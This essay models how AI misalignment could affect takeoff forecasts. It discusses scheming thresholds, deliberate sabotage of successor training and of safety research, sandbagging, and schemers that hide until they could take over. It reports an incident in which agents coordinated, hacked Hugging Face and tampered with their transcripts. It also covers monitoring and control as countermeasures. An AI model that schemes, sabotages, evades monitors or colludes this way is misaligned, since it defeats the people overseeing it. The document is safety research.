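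Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* comes close to describing W. Before anyone builds AI that poses an existential risk, there may be similar AI that doesn't, and alignment work on that AI would be especially valuable. He gives this as a reason to care about takeoff speed, since a faster takeoff leaves less time for such work. But his model has no date at which the safe period ends, so it can't be used to estimate how much time there would be.

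In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) studies the mathematics of AI improving itself and sets risks aside, though he mentions that a single unaligned AI might deliberately corrupt all its successors. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) discuss loss of control at length, but they treat it as a consequence of very fast progress. They think diminishing returns, limited compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow processes such as training runs could slow progress down, but they don't include misalignment among these frictions.

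In December 2025 the forecasters at the AI Futures Project adjusted the model's output by hand for factors it leaves out. Lifland moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid 2032, mainly because of possible data shortages and unknown mistakes in the model. Misalignment could be one of the unknowns, but he gave it no separate weight.

Since August 2026, the AI Futures forecasts have consistently assumed the fastest technically feasible development. Before then, the project's supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but the forecasters hadn't thought much about it, and some assumed there would be none. It is therefore unclear whether a U from an older forecast allows for government intervention. METR's forecast is also conditional. It expects superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately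 slows it.

### Unreliable work

Chan and colleagues note that current AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, so people have to step in. This can slow research and delay U even if no AI ever crosses the scheming threshold.

The natural place to add it is the labour term in METR's growth equation, L / (1 − f), which divides the human researchers among the tasks that AI can't do. This term assumes that a task takes no human time at all once AI does it. Suppose instead that people have to check the AI's work, and that checking takes a fraction c of the time they would need to do the task themselves. The labour term becomes

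L / (1 − f + cf)

At 90% automation, a c of 10% reduces the gain in labour from tenfold to 5.3-fold. At 99%, it reduces the gain from a hundredfold to 9.2-fold. The gain can never exceed 1/c, which here is tenfold, however much AI automates. If α, the exponent on labour, is 0.2, research input at 99% automation is 1.6 times its level without AI, instead of the 2.5 times it would be if c were zero. This makes U later, especially for milestones near full automation.

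Forecasts based on coding uplift already include some effects of misalignment. If an engineer spends an hour fixing an AI's mistakes, the AI's measured speedup is lower. Brendan Halstead made this point in August, in a remark that "epistemics and alignment" might become the bottleneck for the Automated Coder. That remark is the nearest thing to an alignment term in the AI Futures forecasts. Halstead was concerned that technical skill and alignment may be complements, meaning that more of one helps little without more of the other. If alignment improves more slowly than skill, the uplift trend could slow once alignment is the scarcer of the two.

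With Kokotajlo's August medians, (uplift − 1) doubles every five months and the Automated Coder arrives after 21 months, in May 2028. If alignment became the bottleneck after ten months and the doubling time rose to ten months, the Automated Coder would take about 32 months and arrive in spring 2029. Both ten-month figures are only illustrative, because Halstead didn't quantify the bottleneck. Halstead did lower the model's probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, but that was an overall adjustment for several factors.

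### Sabotage

A scheming AI might do bad research on purpose, or, as Chan and colleagues put it, "poison" the development of its successors. Ord gives a version of the growth equation that has a convenient place for this:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here δ is productivity per researcher, λ corresponds to α in METR's equation, and A and β mean the same as they do there. Once AI does all the research, L is compute multiplied by A. Sabotage lowers δ. If compute is fixed and sabotage wastes a fifth of all research, every later level of software efficiency takes 25% longer to reach, so progress that would have taken 12 months takes 15.

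A constant loss delays progress without changing whether it accelerates. It's different if AI gets better at sabotage as it gets better at everything else. Suppose δ shrinks in proportion to A^(−d). The growth rate of software efficiency is then proportional to

A^(λ − β − d)

With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.4, growth accelerates when there is no sabotage. If d is 0.2, each doubling of software efficiency reduces research productivity by 13%, and growth slows down instead. Nobody has the data to estimate d.

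In *GATE*, the corresponding input is the productivity parameter in the equation for software efficiency. GATE also has an "R&D wedge", but it is unsuitable for modeling sabotage because it represents an investor who underestimates the returns to research and so spends too little on it. A developer whose AI is secretly sabotaging research overestimates those returns.

A scheming AI that wants power might sabotage only safety research, since it might prefer more capable successors so long as they share its aims. One of the "sparks of scheming" on N8 Programs' list, GPT-6 Astra's sandbagging, was in safety research. Sabotaging only safety research would delay a U defined by alignment research but not one defined by research on AI capabilities. The developers might mistakenly believe that they had useful alignment researchers.

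Sabotage of this kind begins only once AI crosses the scheming threshold, so it can delay U only if scheming comes first. It therefore lengthens a negative interval but does not change a positive one.

### A pause after scheming comes to light

If developers discover that an AI is scheming, they might stop training new ones, or a government might make them stop. A modeller could represent this by changing the inputs for human labour and compute. Erdil and colleagues suggest that users of *GATE* cap large training runs to imitate regulation, or tax hardware to slow compute growth. The AI Futures Model has explicitly simulated the leading company's training run since August, partly so that forecasters can estimate the effect of policies that reduce the compute available for AI development.

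How long a pause delays U depends on what it stops. If all AI research and training stop for a year before U, then U comes a year later. If training compute stops growing for a year but software research continues at its usual pace, effective compute grows fivefold that year instead of thirteenfold, at the growth rates METR uses for the near term. Making up the difference at the old pace takes about four and a half months, so U comes about that much later.

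Regular short pauses could instead limit how capability grows. Ord mentions compulsory pauses at set capability levels as one possible restriction. His main result concerns the generation time, which is how long one AI takes to produce the next. In his models, capability can head towards infinity by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. If every new AI had to undergo a month of safety checks before working on its successor, there would be at most 12 generations a year, which would rule out that kind of growth. Progress could still be extremely fast if each generation were a big improvement.

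Discovering bad behaviour doesn't guarantee a pause. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 internal OpenAI agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity evaluations in isolation from one another. Instead, the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts, and AI development continued afterwards. Chan and colleagues also warn that an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so a government that starts preparing only after it learns of scheming may act too late to affect U.

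The AI Futures forecasts exclude pauses, so a forecaster who takes U from them and thinks a pause is likely has to add the delay separately.

### Should takeoff models include alignment?

The best argument for leaving misalignment out is that there is so little data. METR calls its parameter ranges basically educated guesses, even though people have been trying to measure those quantities for years. There are no comparable estimates of how much research a scheming AI would spoil, or of how likely its discovery is to cause a pause. METR also thinks the AI Futures Model's many parameters make it harder to understand and more prone to overfitting. Adding several guessed parameters for alignment would make this worse.

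Leaving alignment out also separates the question of how fast AI development could go from the question of whether something will slow it down. The AI Futures forecasters think it is more informative to forecast development at the fastest technically feasible pace than to factor in the likelihood of various slowdowns. People who disagree about whether governments will intervene can then use the same forecast and adjust it themselves.

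But the questions are separate only if misalignment doesn't affect the pace of research. A model without these terms has in effect set the cost of checking, the damage from sabotage and the chance of a pause to zero, apart from whatever today's speedup data already include. For most parameters a guess could be wrong in either direction. Here almost every correction makes U later. (A schemer that worked unusually hard on capabilities would be an exception.)

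Leaving out misalignment is probably tolerable when forecasting an Automated Coder that arrives within a year or two, because the uplift data reflect how unreliable AI is now and that has little time to change. It is a bigger problem for TED-AI or superintelligence, because by then AI does nearly all the research and people are less able to check it. For those milestones, running the model both with and without the extra misalignment terms would be better than building a single guess about alignment into the main forecast.

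## How can a scheming threshold be added to a capability forecast?

A forecaster can get a scheming date from a takeoff model without rebuilding it. Each run of the model already produces a path of rising capability over time. The forecaster adds a separate assumption about how scheming depends on capability, then uses the path to convert capability levels into years.

Let u be the capability level at which AI reaches the stated usefulness, and x the level at which it crosses the stated scheming threshold. If capability only rises, AI crosses the scheming threshold first exactly when x is below u, so a forecaster can determine the order without dates. Takeoff speed affects the length of the interval between the two events, but not their order. Researchers disagree about what should count as crossing the threshold (Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, calls the definition of scheming "pretty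 unclear"), so x depends on the forecaster's definition.

Forecasters can describe x in at least four ways.

### A fixed level with uncertainty around it

The simplest way is to treat x as a single number that nobody knows exactly. Measure capability c in OOMs of effective compute above the AI of late 2025. Then

P(x ≤ c) = q × Φ((c − μ) / σ)

where q is the probability that AI ever crosses the threshold, μ is the forecaster's median for the level if it does, σ is the spread around that median, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given point.

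Suppose, for illustration, that AI becomes useful at 12 OOMs, μ is 14 OOMs, σ is 4, and q is 60%. The usefulness level is half a σ below the median, and Φ(−0.5) is 0.31. Multiplying by q gives a 19% chance that scheming starts before AI becomes useful. There is a 41% chance that it starts later and a 40% chance that it never starts. If σ is 8 and the median stays at 14 OOMs, the chance that scheming starts first rises to 24%.

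A forecaster who believes today's AI is below the threshold also has to remove the part of the distribution below today's AI and rescale the rest. With σ at 8, that part contains about 2% of the probability, and the correction lowers the 24% to 22%. The correction will be bigger if AI gains another 6 OOMs without scheming.

Measurements could in principle inform μ. Scheming needs certain abilities, such as knowing about one's own training and combining several remembered facts without writing out the steps. Researchers could test those abilities in AIs of different sizes and extrapolate. They would probably find more than one threshold, because scheming in readable text takes less ability, and is easier to catch, than scheming silently within the single pass through the network that produces each word.

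These measurements could be used to estimate when AI could scheme, but not its propensity to do so. The formula also assumes that the probability of scheming depends only on effective compute. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, closely ties his estimate of that probability to how well an AI can think through complex plans in a form that people can't read. He expects the odds to rise a lot if developers switch to "neuralese", in which AI reasons or keeps its memories in strings of numbers instead of words. The formula would give two AIs with equal effective compute the same probability even if one thought in English and the other in neuralese, or if only one was carefully monitored by its developer.

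### A probability at one milestone

Many published estimates give only the probability p that AI is scheming when it reaches a particular milestone M:

P(AI at M is scheming) = p

In January 2025, Greenblatt put the probability of scheming at about 25% for the first AIs that can make top human experts obsolete. Carlsmith also estimated roughly 25% in 2023, for somewhat-better-than-human AI that pursues goals, understands its own situation and is trained with the standard methods of the time. The essay *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* gives about 15% for the first AIs that speed up alignment research tenfold, down from the roughly 25% its author might have guessed in 2022.

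The three estimates are only loosely comparable because their milestones and assumptions differ. The 15% estimate allows for whatever countermeasures people might use, while Carlsmith's 25% assumes baseline methods. He thought fairly simple changes to training might reduce it.

An estimate of this kind gives some information about the sign of W. If the usefulness date is the date of M, and AI that starts scheming doesn't stop, then p is the probability that scheming has arrived by the usefulness date. But the estimate doesn't give a scheming date. Two forecasters could both put p at 25% and disagree about the other 75% of cases. One might think that AI which isn't scheming at M never will, so the interval has no end. The other might be certain that the next generation after M will scheme, so the interval lasts one generation. These forecasters would recommend completely different plans. The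 estimate also doesn't show how long before M scheming began in the 25% of cases where it came first.

Estimating the chance of scheming at several capability milestones helps. In 2026 Greenblatt tentatively thought that in 2024 he would have given AI at the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview about a 2% chance of being a schemer, assuming no big change in architecture. He guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that Mythos Preview multiplied AI research labour by 1.6. An unpublished draft from October 2024 had about 4% for AI that triples it. He also expected two thirds of the scheming at that stage to be inept, which left a little over 1% for reasonably competent scheming.

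These figures can be combined with the 25% from three months later if we again assume that scheming doesn't stop once it starts. If AI gets past the Mythos level without scheming, the chance that scheming appears by the threefold level is (4 − 2) / 98, or about 2%. If AI gets past the threefold level without scheming, the chance that it appears by the time top experts are obsolete is (25 − 4) / 96, or about 22%. So 21 of the 25 percentage points fall in this last interval, which is also when AI becomes most useful for research.

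These numbers are now dated. Greenblatt says he has since lowered his odds of scheming before full automation of AI research by a decent amount, mainly because he now thinks neuralese is less likely to arrive before then. He has also raised his estimate of how badly AI companies will handle the problem. The 4% is better documented because it was in writing, while the 2% was recalled after the event.

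The numbers also provide little information about what happens above expert level. On Dwarkesh Podcast's *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, Greenblatt thought it "pretty likely" that AI would be scheming coherently once it was very superhuman. He also put the chance of an AI takeover by 2040 at around 35 or 40%. That figure is not a scheming probability, because it includes takeovers by AIs that have no hidden long-term plan and seize control to get a high score on their task.

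### A hazard at each capability level

A forecast posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2025 covers the whole range of capability. It divides capability into levels and gives each level a hazard, which is the probability that scheming first appears there if it has not appeared below. Write h₁, h₂ and so on for the hazards. The probability of getting through level k without scheming is

Qₖ = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₖ)

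and the probability that scheming first appears at level k is

Pₖ = hₖ × Qₖ₋₁

The probability that it ever appears is 1 minus the last Q.

The forecast has five capability levels, spaced 6 OOMs apart. "Current" is the AI of 2025. "GPT-6" is only the forecaster's label for the level 6 OOMs above that. "Professional", at 12 OOMs, is about as good as the 100,000th-best human researcher, and the forecaster assumes that AI at this level automates AI research. "Best Human" is at 18 OOMs and "Superhuman" is at 24.

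The hazards depend on how careful the developer is, with scenarios taken from *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025). In Plan A, strong international cooperation allows ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years. In Plan C, the leading company uses its lead of two to nine months for safety work. In Plan D, a small team at the company cares about safety but the company as a whole doesn't, and in Plan E hardly anyone there does. Greenblatt put the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. The November forecaster gave Plans A and B a combined probability of 15%, Plan C 25%, Plan D 45% and Plan E 15%, which they described as somewhat more optimistic than Greenblatt.

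| Scenario | Weight | Current | GPT-6 | Professional | Best Human | Superhuman |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plans A–C | 40% | 0% | 2% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Plan D | 45% | 0% | 15% | 25% | 30% | 12% |
| Plan E | 15% | 0% | 18% | 50% | 70% | 12% |

The forecaster assumes that developers who catch an AI scheming will quickly stop it. They might withdraw the AI, train against the behaviour, or convince later AIs that scheming won't benefit them. Scheming therefore becomes established at roughly the capability level where AI can hide it. The threshold in this forecast combines capability and propensity, so it would be wrong to add a separate delay for AI becoming able to hide its scheming.

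Hazards are low at the first levels for careful developers because they monitor the AI's written reasoning, its internal activity and its use of tools. They also keep information about its training and deployment out of its data, so the AI would have to work out for itself how to evade the monitoring. The forecaster thinks this would be very difficult at the GPT-6 level and difficult at the Professional level. Under Plans D and E, even weak AI may seek power when it can, and safety measures are missing, easy to subvert, or described in text that the AI has read.

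The hazards differ even more at the Best Human level. Careful developers now have trustworthy Professional AIs to do their monitoring and safety research, whereas Plan E developers have the same AIs but haven't used them for this. Plan D's hazard is in between, because its small safety team can also use AI labour, and the much larger careless faction's advantage shrinks as both groups run into diminishing returns.

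The hazards then fall to 10–12% at the Superhuman level because they are conditional on the developer already having Best Human AI that isn't scheming. The forecaster expects such AI to look after its developer's interests even if the company's leaders misjudge the risks. This is a substantial assumption, and not everyone shares it. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt imagined well-behaved AIs that take over the safety research, try hard, and report that they can't align their successors in time.

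The probability that a Plan D developer gets past GPT-6 before scheming appears is 0.85. The chance that scheming first appears at Professional is 0.85 × 0.25, or 21%, which leaves a 64% chance that it has not yet appeared. The chance that it first appears at Best Human is 0.64 × 0.30, or 19%, which leaves 45%. The same calculation for each scenario gives the following probabilities that scheming has not yet appeared.

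| Scenario | After GPT-6 | After Professional | After Best Human | After Superhuman |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plans A–C | 98% | 88% | 79% | 71% |
| Plan D | 85% | 64% | 45% | 39% |
| Plan E | 82% | 41% | 12% | 11% |

Weighting the scenarios by 40%, 45% and 15% produces totals that differ from those in the original post.

| Where scheming first appears | Recomputed from the hazards | Stated in the post | Recomputed share, if scheming appears at all |
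| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Professional | 20% | 20% | 38% |
| Best Human | 16% | 19% | 32% |
| Superhuman | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Anywhere | 52% | 56% | |
| Never | 48% | 44% | |

The difference almost certainly comes from the order of two steps. If one first averages the hazards across scenarios, always with the original weights, and then does the survival calculation once, the results match every number in the "stated" column. But the weights should change, because a developer who has built Professional AI without any scheming is more likely to be a careful one. By that point, the probability of Plans A–C has risen from 40% to 50%, and that of Plan E has fallen from 15% to 9%. The average hazard at Best Human is therefore 23%, not the 28% that the fixed weights give.

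An error of four percentage points hardly matters when the inputs are this rough, but the same mistake is easy to make with any uncertain hazard. If a forecaster isn't sure whether scheming is easy or hard to prevent, each level passed without scheming is evidence that it's easy to prevent. A calculation that uses the average hazard at every level ignores that evidence, so it overstates the total probability of scheming.

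If scheming appears at all, it first appears below the research-automation level in about 20% of cases, at that level in 38% and above it in 43%. (The shares total 101% because of rounding.) Careful developers are less likely to get schemers, and those they do get tend to appear at higher capability levels, when AI has already been useful. Under Plans A–C, 59% of the cases in which scheming appears are above the research-automation level, compared with 34% under Plan E.

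The main uncertainty for W is in the 38%, because the forecast gives no starting point for scheming within the gap between GPT-6 and Professional, which is six OOMs, or a factor of a million in effective compute. The overall chance that scheming comes first is 30% if scheming in that gap starts before AI can automate research, and 10% if it starts only once AI can.

A simulation has to choose. The easiest option is to spread each hazard evenly over the OOMs in its gap. For Plan D, the 25% at Professional becomes

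1 − 0.75^(1/6) ≈ 4.7%

per OOM. Each run then draws a scenario, goes up the scale one OOM at a time, and draws a random number at each step to decide whether scheming starts there. This puts all of the Professional hazard below 12 OOMs, so it favours the 30% answer. A forecaster who thinks research ability itself makes scheming possible should put more of the hazard at the top of the gap.

The hazard form covers only the first appearance of scheming, so it doesn't show whether a developer who catches it will get trustworthy AI at the next level. The forecaster thinks later AIs are more likely to scheme if earlier ones did, partly because the same causes are probably still present and partly because schemers can sabotage the training of their successors. It also fixes a developer's plan for the whole run, though a bad scare might well move a company from D to C.

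Having several developers also raises the risk. If two Plan D companies both build GPT-6-level AI and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one gets a schemer is 28%, compared with 15% for one company. AI companies use similar methods, so their risks are probably far from independent, and the true figure would be between 15% and 28%. This matters if S is the date of the first scheming AI anywhere, rather than the first at the company whose research AI sets U.

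### Separate levels for hiding and for takeover

All three approaches so far have one threshold. Greenblatt has argued for thinking about two: a level X above which schemers can reliably hide, and a higher level Y at which AIs could together take over. A simulation can draw X first and then a gap g that is never negative:

Y = X + g

X and Y are better drawn jointly, because independent draws sometimes put the takeover threshold (Y) below the hiding threshold (X). This happens in about 3% of runs if both are normally distributed, with means of 10 OOMs for X and 18 for Y and a standard deviation of 3 for each.

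He argues that if schemers at different levels are allied enough that each is content to let a later one take over, those above X have no reason to reveal themselves before Y, so they wait. Developers can then study only the schemers they catch, which are below X, but their methods have to keep working up to Y. The schemers they catch may also be a misleading sample, since AIs that are bad at hiding may differ in other ways from AIs that are good at it. Schemers just below X would be better to study, but developers will miss many of them. When a countermeasure seems to work, developers won't know whether it removed the scheming or made the AI slightly better at hiding it.

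Greenblatt calls this situation relatively pessimistic but not totally implausible, and he thinks even some of its features could cause serious trouble. He suggests deliberately creating schemers whose goals other AIs don't share, because these schemers would have more reason to take risks or to confess in exchange for a deal.

The alliance between generations is the most doubtful part of the argument. An AI that wants power for itself gains nothing if a successor with other goals takes over. It would have to act before it was replaced, probably below Y, and it might fail visibly. Greenblatt made the argument to a researcher who doubted that one generation would acquire hidden aims and then wait for another generation several steps later. That researcher expected any propensity for covert misbehaviour to change gradually and become observable well before superintelligence. Greenblatt broadly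 agreed that people will probably be able to study real schemers in advance, but he thought this could easily go badly, especially if a software intelligence explosion leaves little time.

Two levels give two intervals. The interval from u to X describes how long developers can rely on their tests, and the interval from u to Y describes how long they have before the AI could take over. If AI becomes useful at u = 12 OOMs, with X = 10 and Y = 16, the first interval is −2 OOMs and the second is +4. A forecaster with a single threshold would report only one of these, depending on which level they had in mind. In this example, developers get useful AI before takeover is possible, but they can't tell from its behaviour whether to trust its research.

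X and Y are both capability thresholds, so this form needs a separate estimate of the AI's propensity to scheme. The forecaster could combine it with hazards and assume that scheming which appears below X will probably be discovered and end, while scheming that appears between X and Y will persist. Y also fits poorly on a scale of effective compute, because how capable an AI must be to take over depends on what people have already put under its control. An AI that already runs the factories and computer networks needs much less skill than one that has to break into them.

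### Where the numbers come from

Nobody has measured any of these hazards. The November forecaster admits that the probabilities are "based on vibes" and that the conversions between effective compute and human ability are very rough point estimates. A sceptic can fairly object that multiplying such numbers together produces percentages that only look like findings.

Halving every hazard in the table shows how much the forecast depends on them. The total probability of scheming falls from 52% to 31%, but the distribution across levels changes much less. If scheming appears, it now begins below the research-automation level in 17% of cases, at that level in 35% and above it in 49%. The forecast is therefore a weak guide to whether scheming will happen, and a somewhat better one to where it would begin if the forecaster is right about the relative sizes of the hazards. Those relative sizes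 are also intuitions, and a forecaster who thought weak AI was the most likely to scheme would get a very different distribution.

Existing models also provide some evidence. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* notes that in 2022 its author might have predicted a non-negligible chance of scheming in a model like DeepSeek's R1, which knows a lot about AI training, can reason for many steps and sometimes cheats on its tasks. Yet R1's written reasoning in ordinary training shows no trace of scheming.

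According to the essay, reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, changes the model very little compared with what it has already learned from human text. A few megabytes of examples can teach the base model to reason like R1, while the base model itself contains terabytes. Nearly all the trial and error goes into learning which mathematical methods work, so it puts little pressure on the model to scheme or to stop thinking in ordinary human ways. Theoretical discussions of scheming had mostly missed this, which is a reason to distrust hazards that people predict from theory alone.

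It doesn't follow that the hazards are too high, because the surprises have gone in both directions. One reader objected that an OpenAI model, partway through its training, had reasoned at great length about what the reward might be. The essay's author replied that those examples came from tests whose prompts hinted at scheming. Greenblatt had expected companies not to deploy models that obviously cheat, because he thought the cheating would be easy to train away, and he was wrong.

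Some of the disagreement should become testable. The essay gives a 50% chance that the first AI to speed up safety research tenfold will still reason in steps that people can decipher and condense without much loss of performance. Greenblatt expects neuralese to raise the odds of scheming a lot. A forecaster could therefore split each plan's row in two, one for readable reasoning and one for neuralese, and drop a row once it is clear which kind of reasoning AI uses. The hazards in the remaining row would still be guesses. Greenblatt said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the arguments about misalignment are complicated and hard to judge, and that he may be getting much of it wrong.

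## Can misalignment be modelled as a gradual process instead of a threshold?

The hazard table spreads the possible start of scheming over five capability levels, but each run still switches from no scheming to scheming in a single step. Misalignment might instead spread gradually through the work of building AI. In 2026 EleutherAI published a model of this process, directed by David Johnston. It tracks the share of AI labour that makes future AI harder to oversee, as AI takes over more of the work.

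### What counts as uncooperative

EleutherAI divides the labour that builds new AI into a cooperative pool and an uncooperative pool. Behaviour is uncooperative if it tends to instil the same kind of behaviour in successor systems and if mature audits, run later with better tools on the same AI in the same setting, would flag it. For example, an audit would flag an AI that cheats on a test, but the cheating counts as uncooperative only if it makes later AI more likely to cheat and to pass the habit on, perhaps through training data that the cheating AI writes.

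Misalignment is counted by task, so an AI that misbehaves in 5% of its tasks has 5% of its labour counted in the uncooperative pool. The definition doesn't require a hidden aim or plan, so it is much broader than scheming, and a careless AI could meet it.

A scheming AI that behaves perfectly while it waits for an opportunity is harder to classify. Johnston argues in a companion essay, *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control to AI?*, that watching for a good moment to defect is itself uncooperative, so a sufficiently enlightened auditor would flag it. Real audits might not, so the measured share could leave out some scheming. It also includes a lot of behaviour that isn't scheming.

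*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes a "misalignment cycle" in which each generation of AI inherits the misalignment of the AI that built it. This resembles the requirement that misbehaviour passes itself on. EleutherAI quantifies such a cycle.

### Leakage, self-propagation, repair and evasion

People and cooperative AI sometimes produce uncooperative AI by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage. Leakage goes only one way in the model, since mistakes rarely make AI more cooperative. Uncooperative AI also produces more uncooperative AI, either because new systems inherit a lot from old ones or because uncooperative AI deliberately shapes its successors.

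People and cooperative AI counter this by building a growing stock of monitors, audits, filters and corrected training data. They have to document a type of misbehaviour before they can fix it, and only fixes reduce the pool of uncooperative AI. Meanwhile, misbehaviour gets harder to see, partly because automation creates more activity to watch and makes it more alien, and partly because uncooperative AI works on ways to hide.

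The equation for the uncooperative share is

q_u′ = γ × (F_u / F − q_u)

with

G = k_cu × q_c + k_hu × q_h + k_uu × q_u

F_u = (1 − O_fix) × G

F = q_c + q_h + k_uu × q_u − δ × O_fix × G

The symbols mean:

- q_u and q_c: the uncooperative and cooperative shares of AI labour, which add up to 1.
- q_h: human labour divided by AI labour. The amount of human labour is fixed, so q_h halves whenever AI labour doubles.
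- q_u′: how fast the uncooperative share changes as AI labour grows.
- k_cu and k_hu: the leakage rates of cooperative AI and of people.
- k_uu: how well uncooperative labour reproduces itself compared with cooperative labour, where 1 means equally well.
- G: the uncooperative labour that would arise if nobody fixed anything.
- O_fix: the fraction of misbehaviour that existing fixes cover.
- F_u and F: new uncooperative labour and all new labour, after fixes.
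- δ: the fraction of intercepted labour that is simply lost, as when a filter blocks an output. The rest becomes cooperative labour, as when a developer retrains the AI.
- γ: how quickly new labour replaces old labour, relative to growth.

The uncooperative share of existing labour moves towards the uncooperative share of new labour. For example, if 10% of new labour is uncooperative and 5% of existing labour is, the existing share rises.

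O_fix also changes over time. Let b be the stock of documented but unfixed misbehaviour, s the stock of fixed misbehaviour and e the stock of evasion, all per unit of AI labour. If people and AI are equally good at monitoring, which is the central assumption, then

b′ = c_m × (q_c + q_h) / F − ρ × b − b

s′ = ρ × b − s

e′ = c₀ + a × c_m × q_u / F − e

Here c_m is the productivity of monitoring work, ρ is the rate at which developers fix documented problems, c₀ is the difficulty that automation itself brings, and a is the advantage of evasion over monitoring. The last term in each equation subtracts the stock because growth in AI labour dilutes it. The fraction of misbehaviour that developers can observe is (b + s) / (b + s + e), and O_fix is s / (b + s + e).

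### A clock that runs on AI labour

All these rates are per unit of growth in AI labour, not per unit of calendar time. Growth is measured as the natural logarithm of A/A₀, where A is AI labour now and A₀ is AI labour at the start. EleutherAI assumes that one factor, Λ, can capture everything about the speed of takeoff and that it multiplies the production of both pools equally. Uncooperative labour then grows by Λ × A × F_u and total AI labour by Λ × A × F. Λ cancels when one is divided by the other, so the same fraction of the new labour is uncooperative whether AI labour doubles in five months or in one.

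A forecaster can therefore take the dates from a separate takeoff model, such as the AI Futures Model, and use EleutherAI's equations only for the order of events. But the cancellation holds only if monitoring, fixes and the replacement of old models all speed up along with automation. If some of them depend on people working at a fixed pace, a fast takeoff is more dangerous than these equations imply. EleutherAI lists the replacement of old models as one process that might run at a human pace.

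A measures AI labour by its effect on progress in AI development, not by the number of AI systems or hours. When AI labour equals human labour, which EleutherAI calls parity, removing the AI would roughly halve that progress.

### The central run

EleutherAI estimated today's uncooperative share from observed misbehaviour. OpenAI's monitoring of ordinary use had found deception rates from about 4.8% in an older model to 1.6% in a newer one. *Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026) found that Google's Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated coding and research tasks. EleutherAI took 2.5% as the observed rate and guessed that developers observe half of all misbehaviour, which would make the true share 5%. It then assumed that this share is currently stable and solved for the leakage rate that would keep it stable, which is 6.2% for both people and AI.

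The other central values are:

| Input | Central value | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human labour per unit of AI labour | 5 | AI speeds up AI developers by about 20% |
| Doubling time of AI labour | 5 months | Between the doubling times of AI revenue (7.2 months) and of compute times algorithmic efficiency (3 to 3.6 months) |
| Fix rate, ρ | 1.27 | Known kinds of misbehaviour halve about every four months in Anthropic's audits |
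| Evasion advantage, a | 2 | Judgement: AI has more to lose from one failed evasion than monitors have from one miss |
| Self-propagation, k_uu | 1 | A starting point, without strong evidence |
| Loss from interception, δ | 0.7 | Rule of thumb; the results depend on it only weakly |
| Replacement rate, γ | 1.75 | A major model release about every six months |

With these inputs, for each unit of AI labour, people and cooperative AI leak 0.37 units into the uncooperative pool, and the pool adds 0.05 by reproducing itself. Fixes intercept 28% of this 0.42 total. The remaining 0.30 units make up 5.1% of the roughly 5.9 units of new labour, so the uncooperative share hardly changes at first.

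The uncooperative share then rises as AI labour outgrows human labour. AI leaks at the same rate as the people it replaces, but people have no uncooperative pool that reproduces itself, so self-propagation becomes a larger part of the total. AI labour matches human labour after about a year, with no special effect on the share. The share passes 10%, which EleutherAI somewhat arbitrarily treats as the line for high risk, when AI labour is about ten times human labour. It passes 20% only when AI labour is thousands of times human labour, and settles at about 25%.

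The uncooperative share of labour is only weakly stable. The equations imply that if the share were 50%, about 49% of new labour would be uncooperative, so the share would fall extremely slowly. If uncooperative labour reproduced itself 3–4% more effectively, that would be enough to cancel this decline, and the uncooperative pool would then take over completely.

| Change to the central run | Long-run uncooperative share |
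| --- | --- |
| None | About 25% |
| Leakage from AI about half as high | Under 10% |
| Self-propagation at least 30% weaker | Under 10% |
| Three times as much monitoring | Under 10% |
| Fix rate six times as high | Under 10% |
| Fix rate extremely high | About 8% |
| Self-propagation 3–4% stronger | Complete takeover |
| Only a tenth of misbehaviour self-propagating | About 1.5% |

Raising the fix rate has limited benefits because developers can fix only what they have observed. The starting share and the leakage rate of people don't affect the long-run result, since human labour eventually becomes negligible. EleutherAI concludes that too little is invested in safety and suggests roughly tripling the investment, though it calls the approach behind that figure crude.

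The starting point is already out of date. Pistillo and colleagues report that in November OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. This measures time rather than contribution, so it doesn't mean AI labour has reached parity with human labour. Lifland and colleagues' estimate that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast is closer to what EleutherAI means by A. It would raise the starting value of AI labour from 0.2 to 0.7 times human labour, which is about half a doubling short of parity. If the uncooperative share is still 5% and stable, the same balance gives a leakage rate of about 5% and a long-run share of about 18%. That share is still well above the 10% line, but the central result depends a good deal on the date of the calibration.

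### Crossing times as intervals

To allow for uncertainty, EleutherAI drew seven parameters randomly and independently, and discarded combinations in which observability would currently be changing by more than ten percentage points a year. In 35% of the remaining runs, the uncooperative share stayed below 10% in the long term.

The dates on which the other runs cross a line can serve as a distribution of W. Here the usefulness date is the date of parity, and the date on which the uncooperative share first reaches 20% replaces the scheming date. The published crossing times cover only the runs that end above 20%. About 12% of the high-risk runs settle between 10% and 20%, so about 57% of all runs end above 20%, and multiplying by 57% gives the last column.

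| Runs that end above 20% | AI labour relative to human labour at the crossing | Time after parity | Cumulative share of all runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fastest tenth | Up to about 1 | Around parity or earlier | 6% |
| Fastest quarter | Up to about 2 | Within about 5 months | 14% |
| Faster half | Up to about 10 | Within about 1.4 years | 29% |
| Fastest three quarters | Up to about 200 | Within a little over 3 years | 43% |

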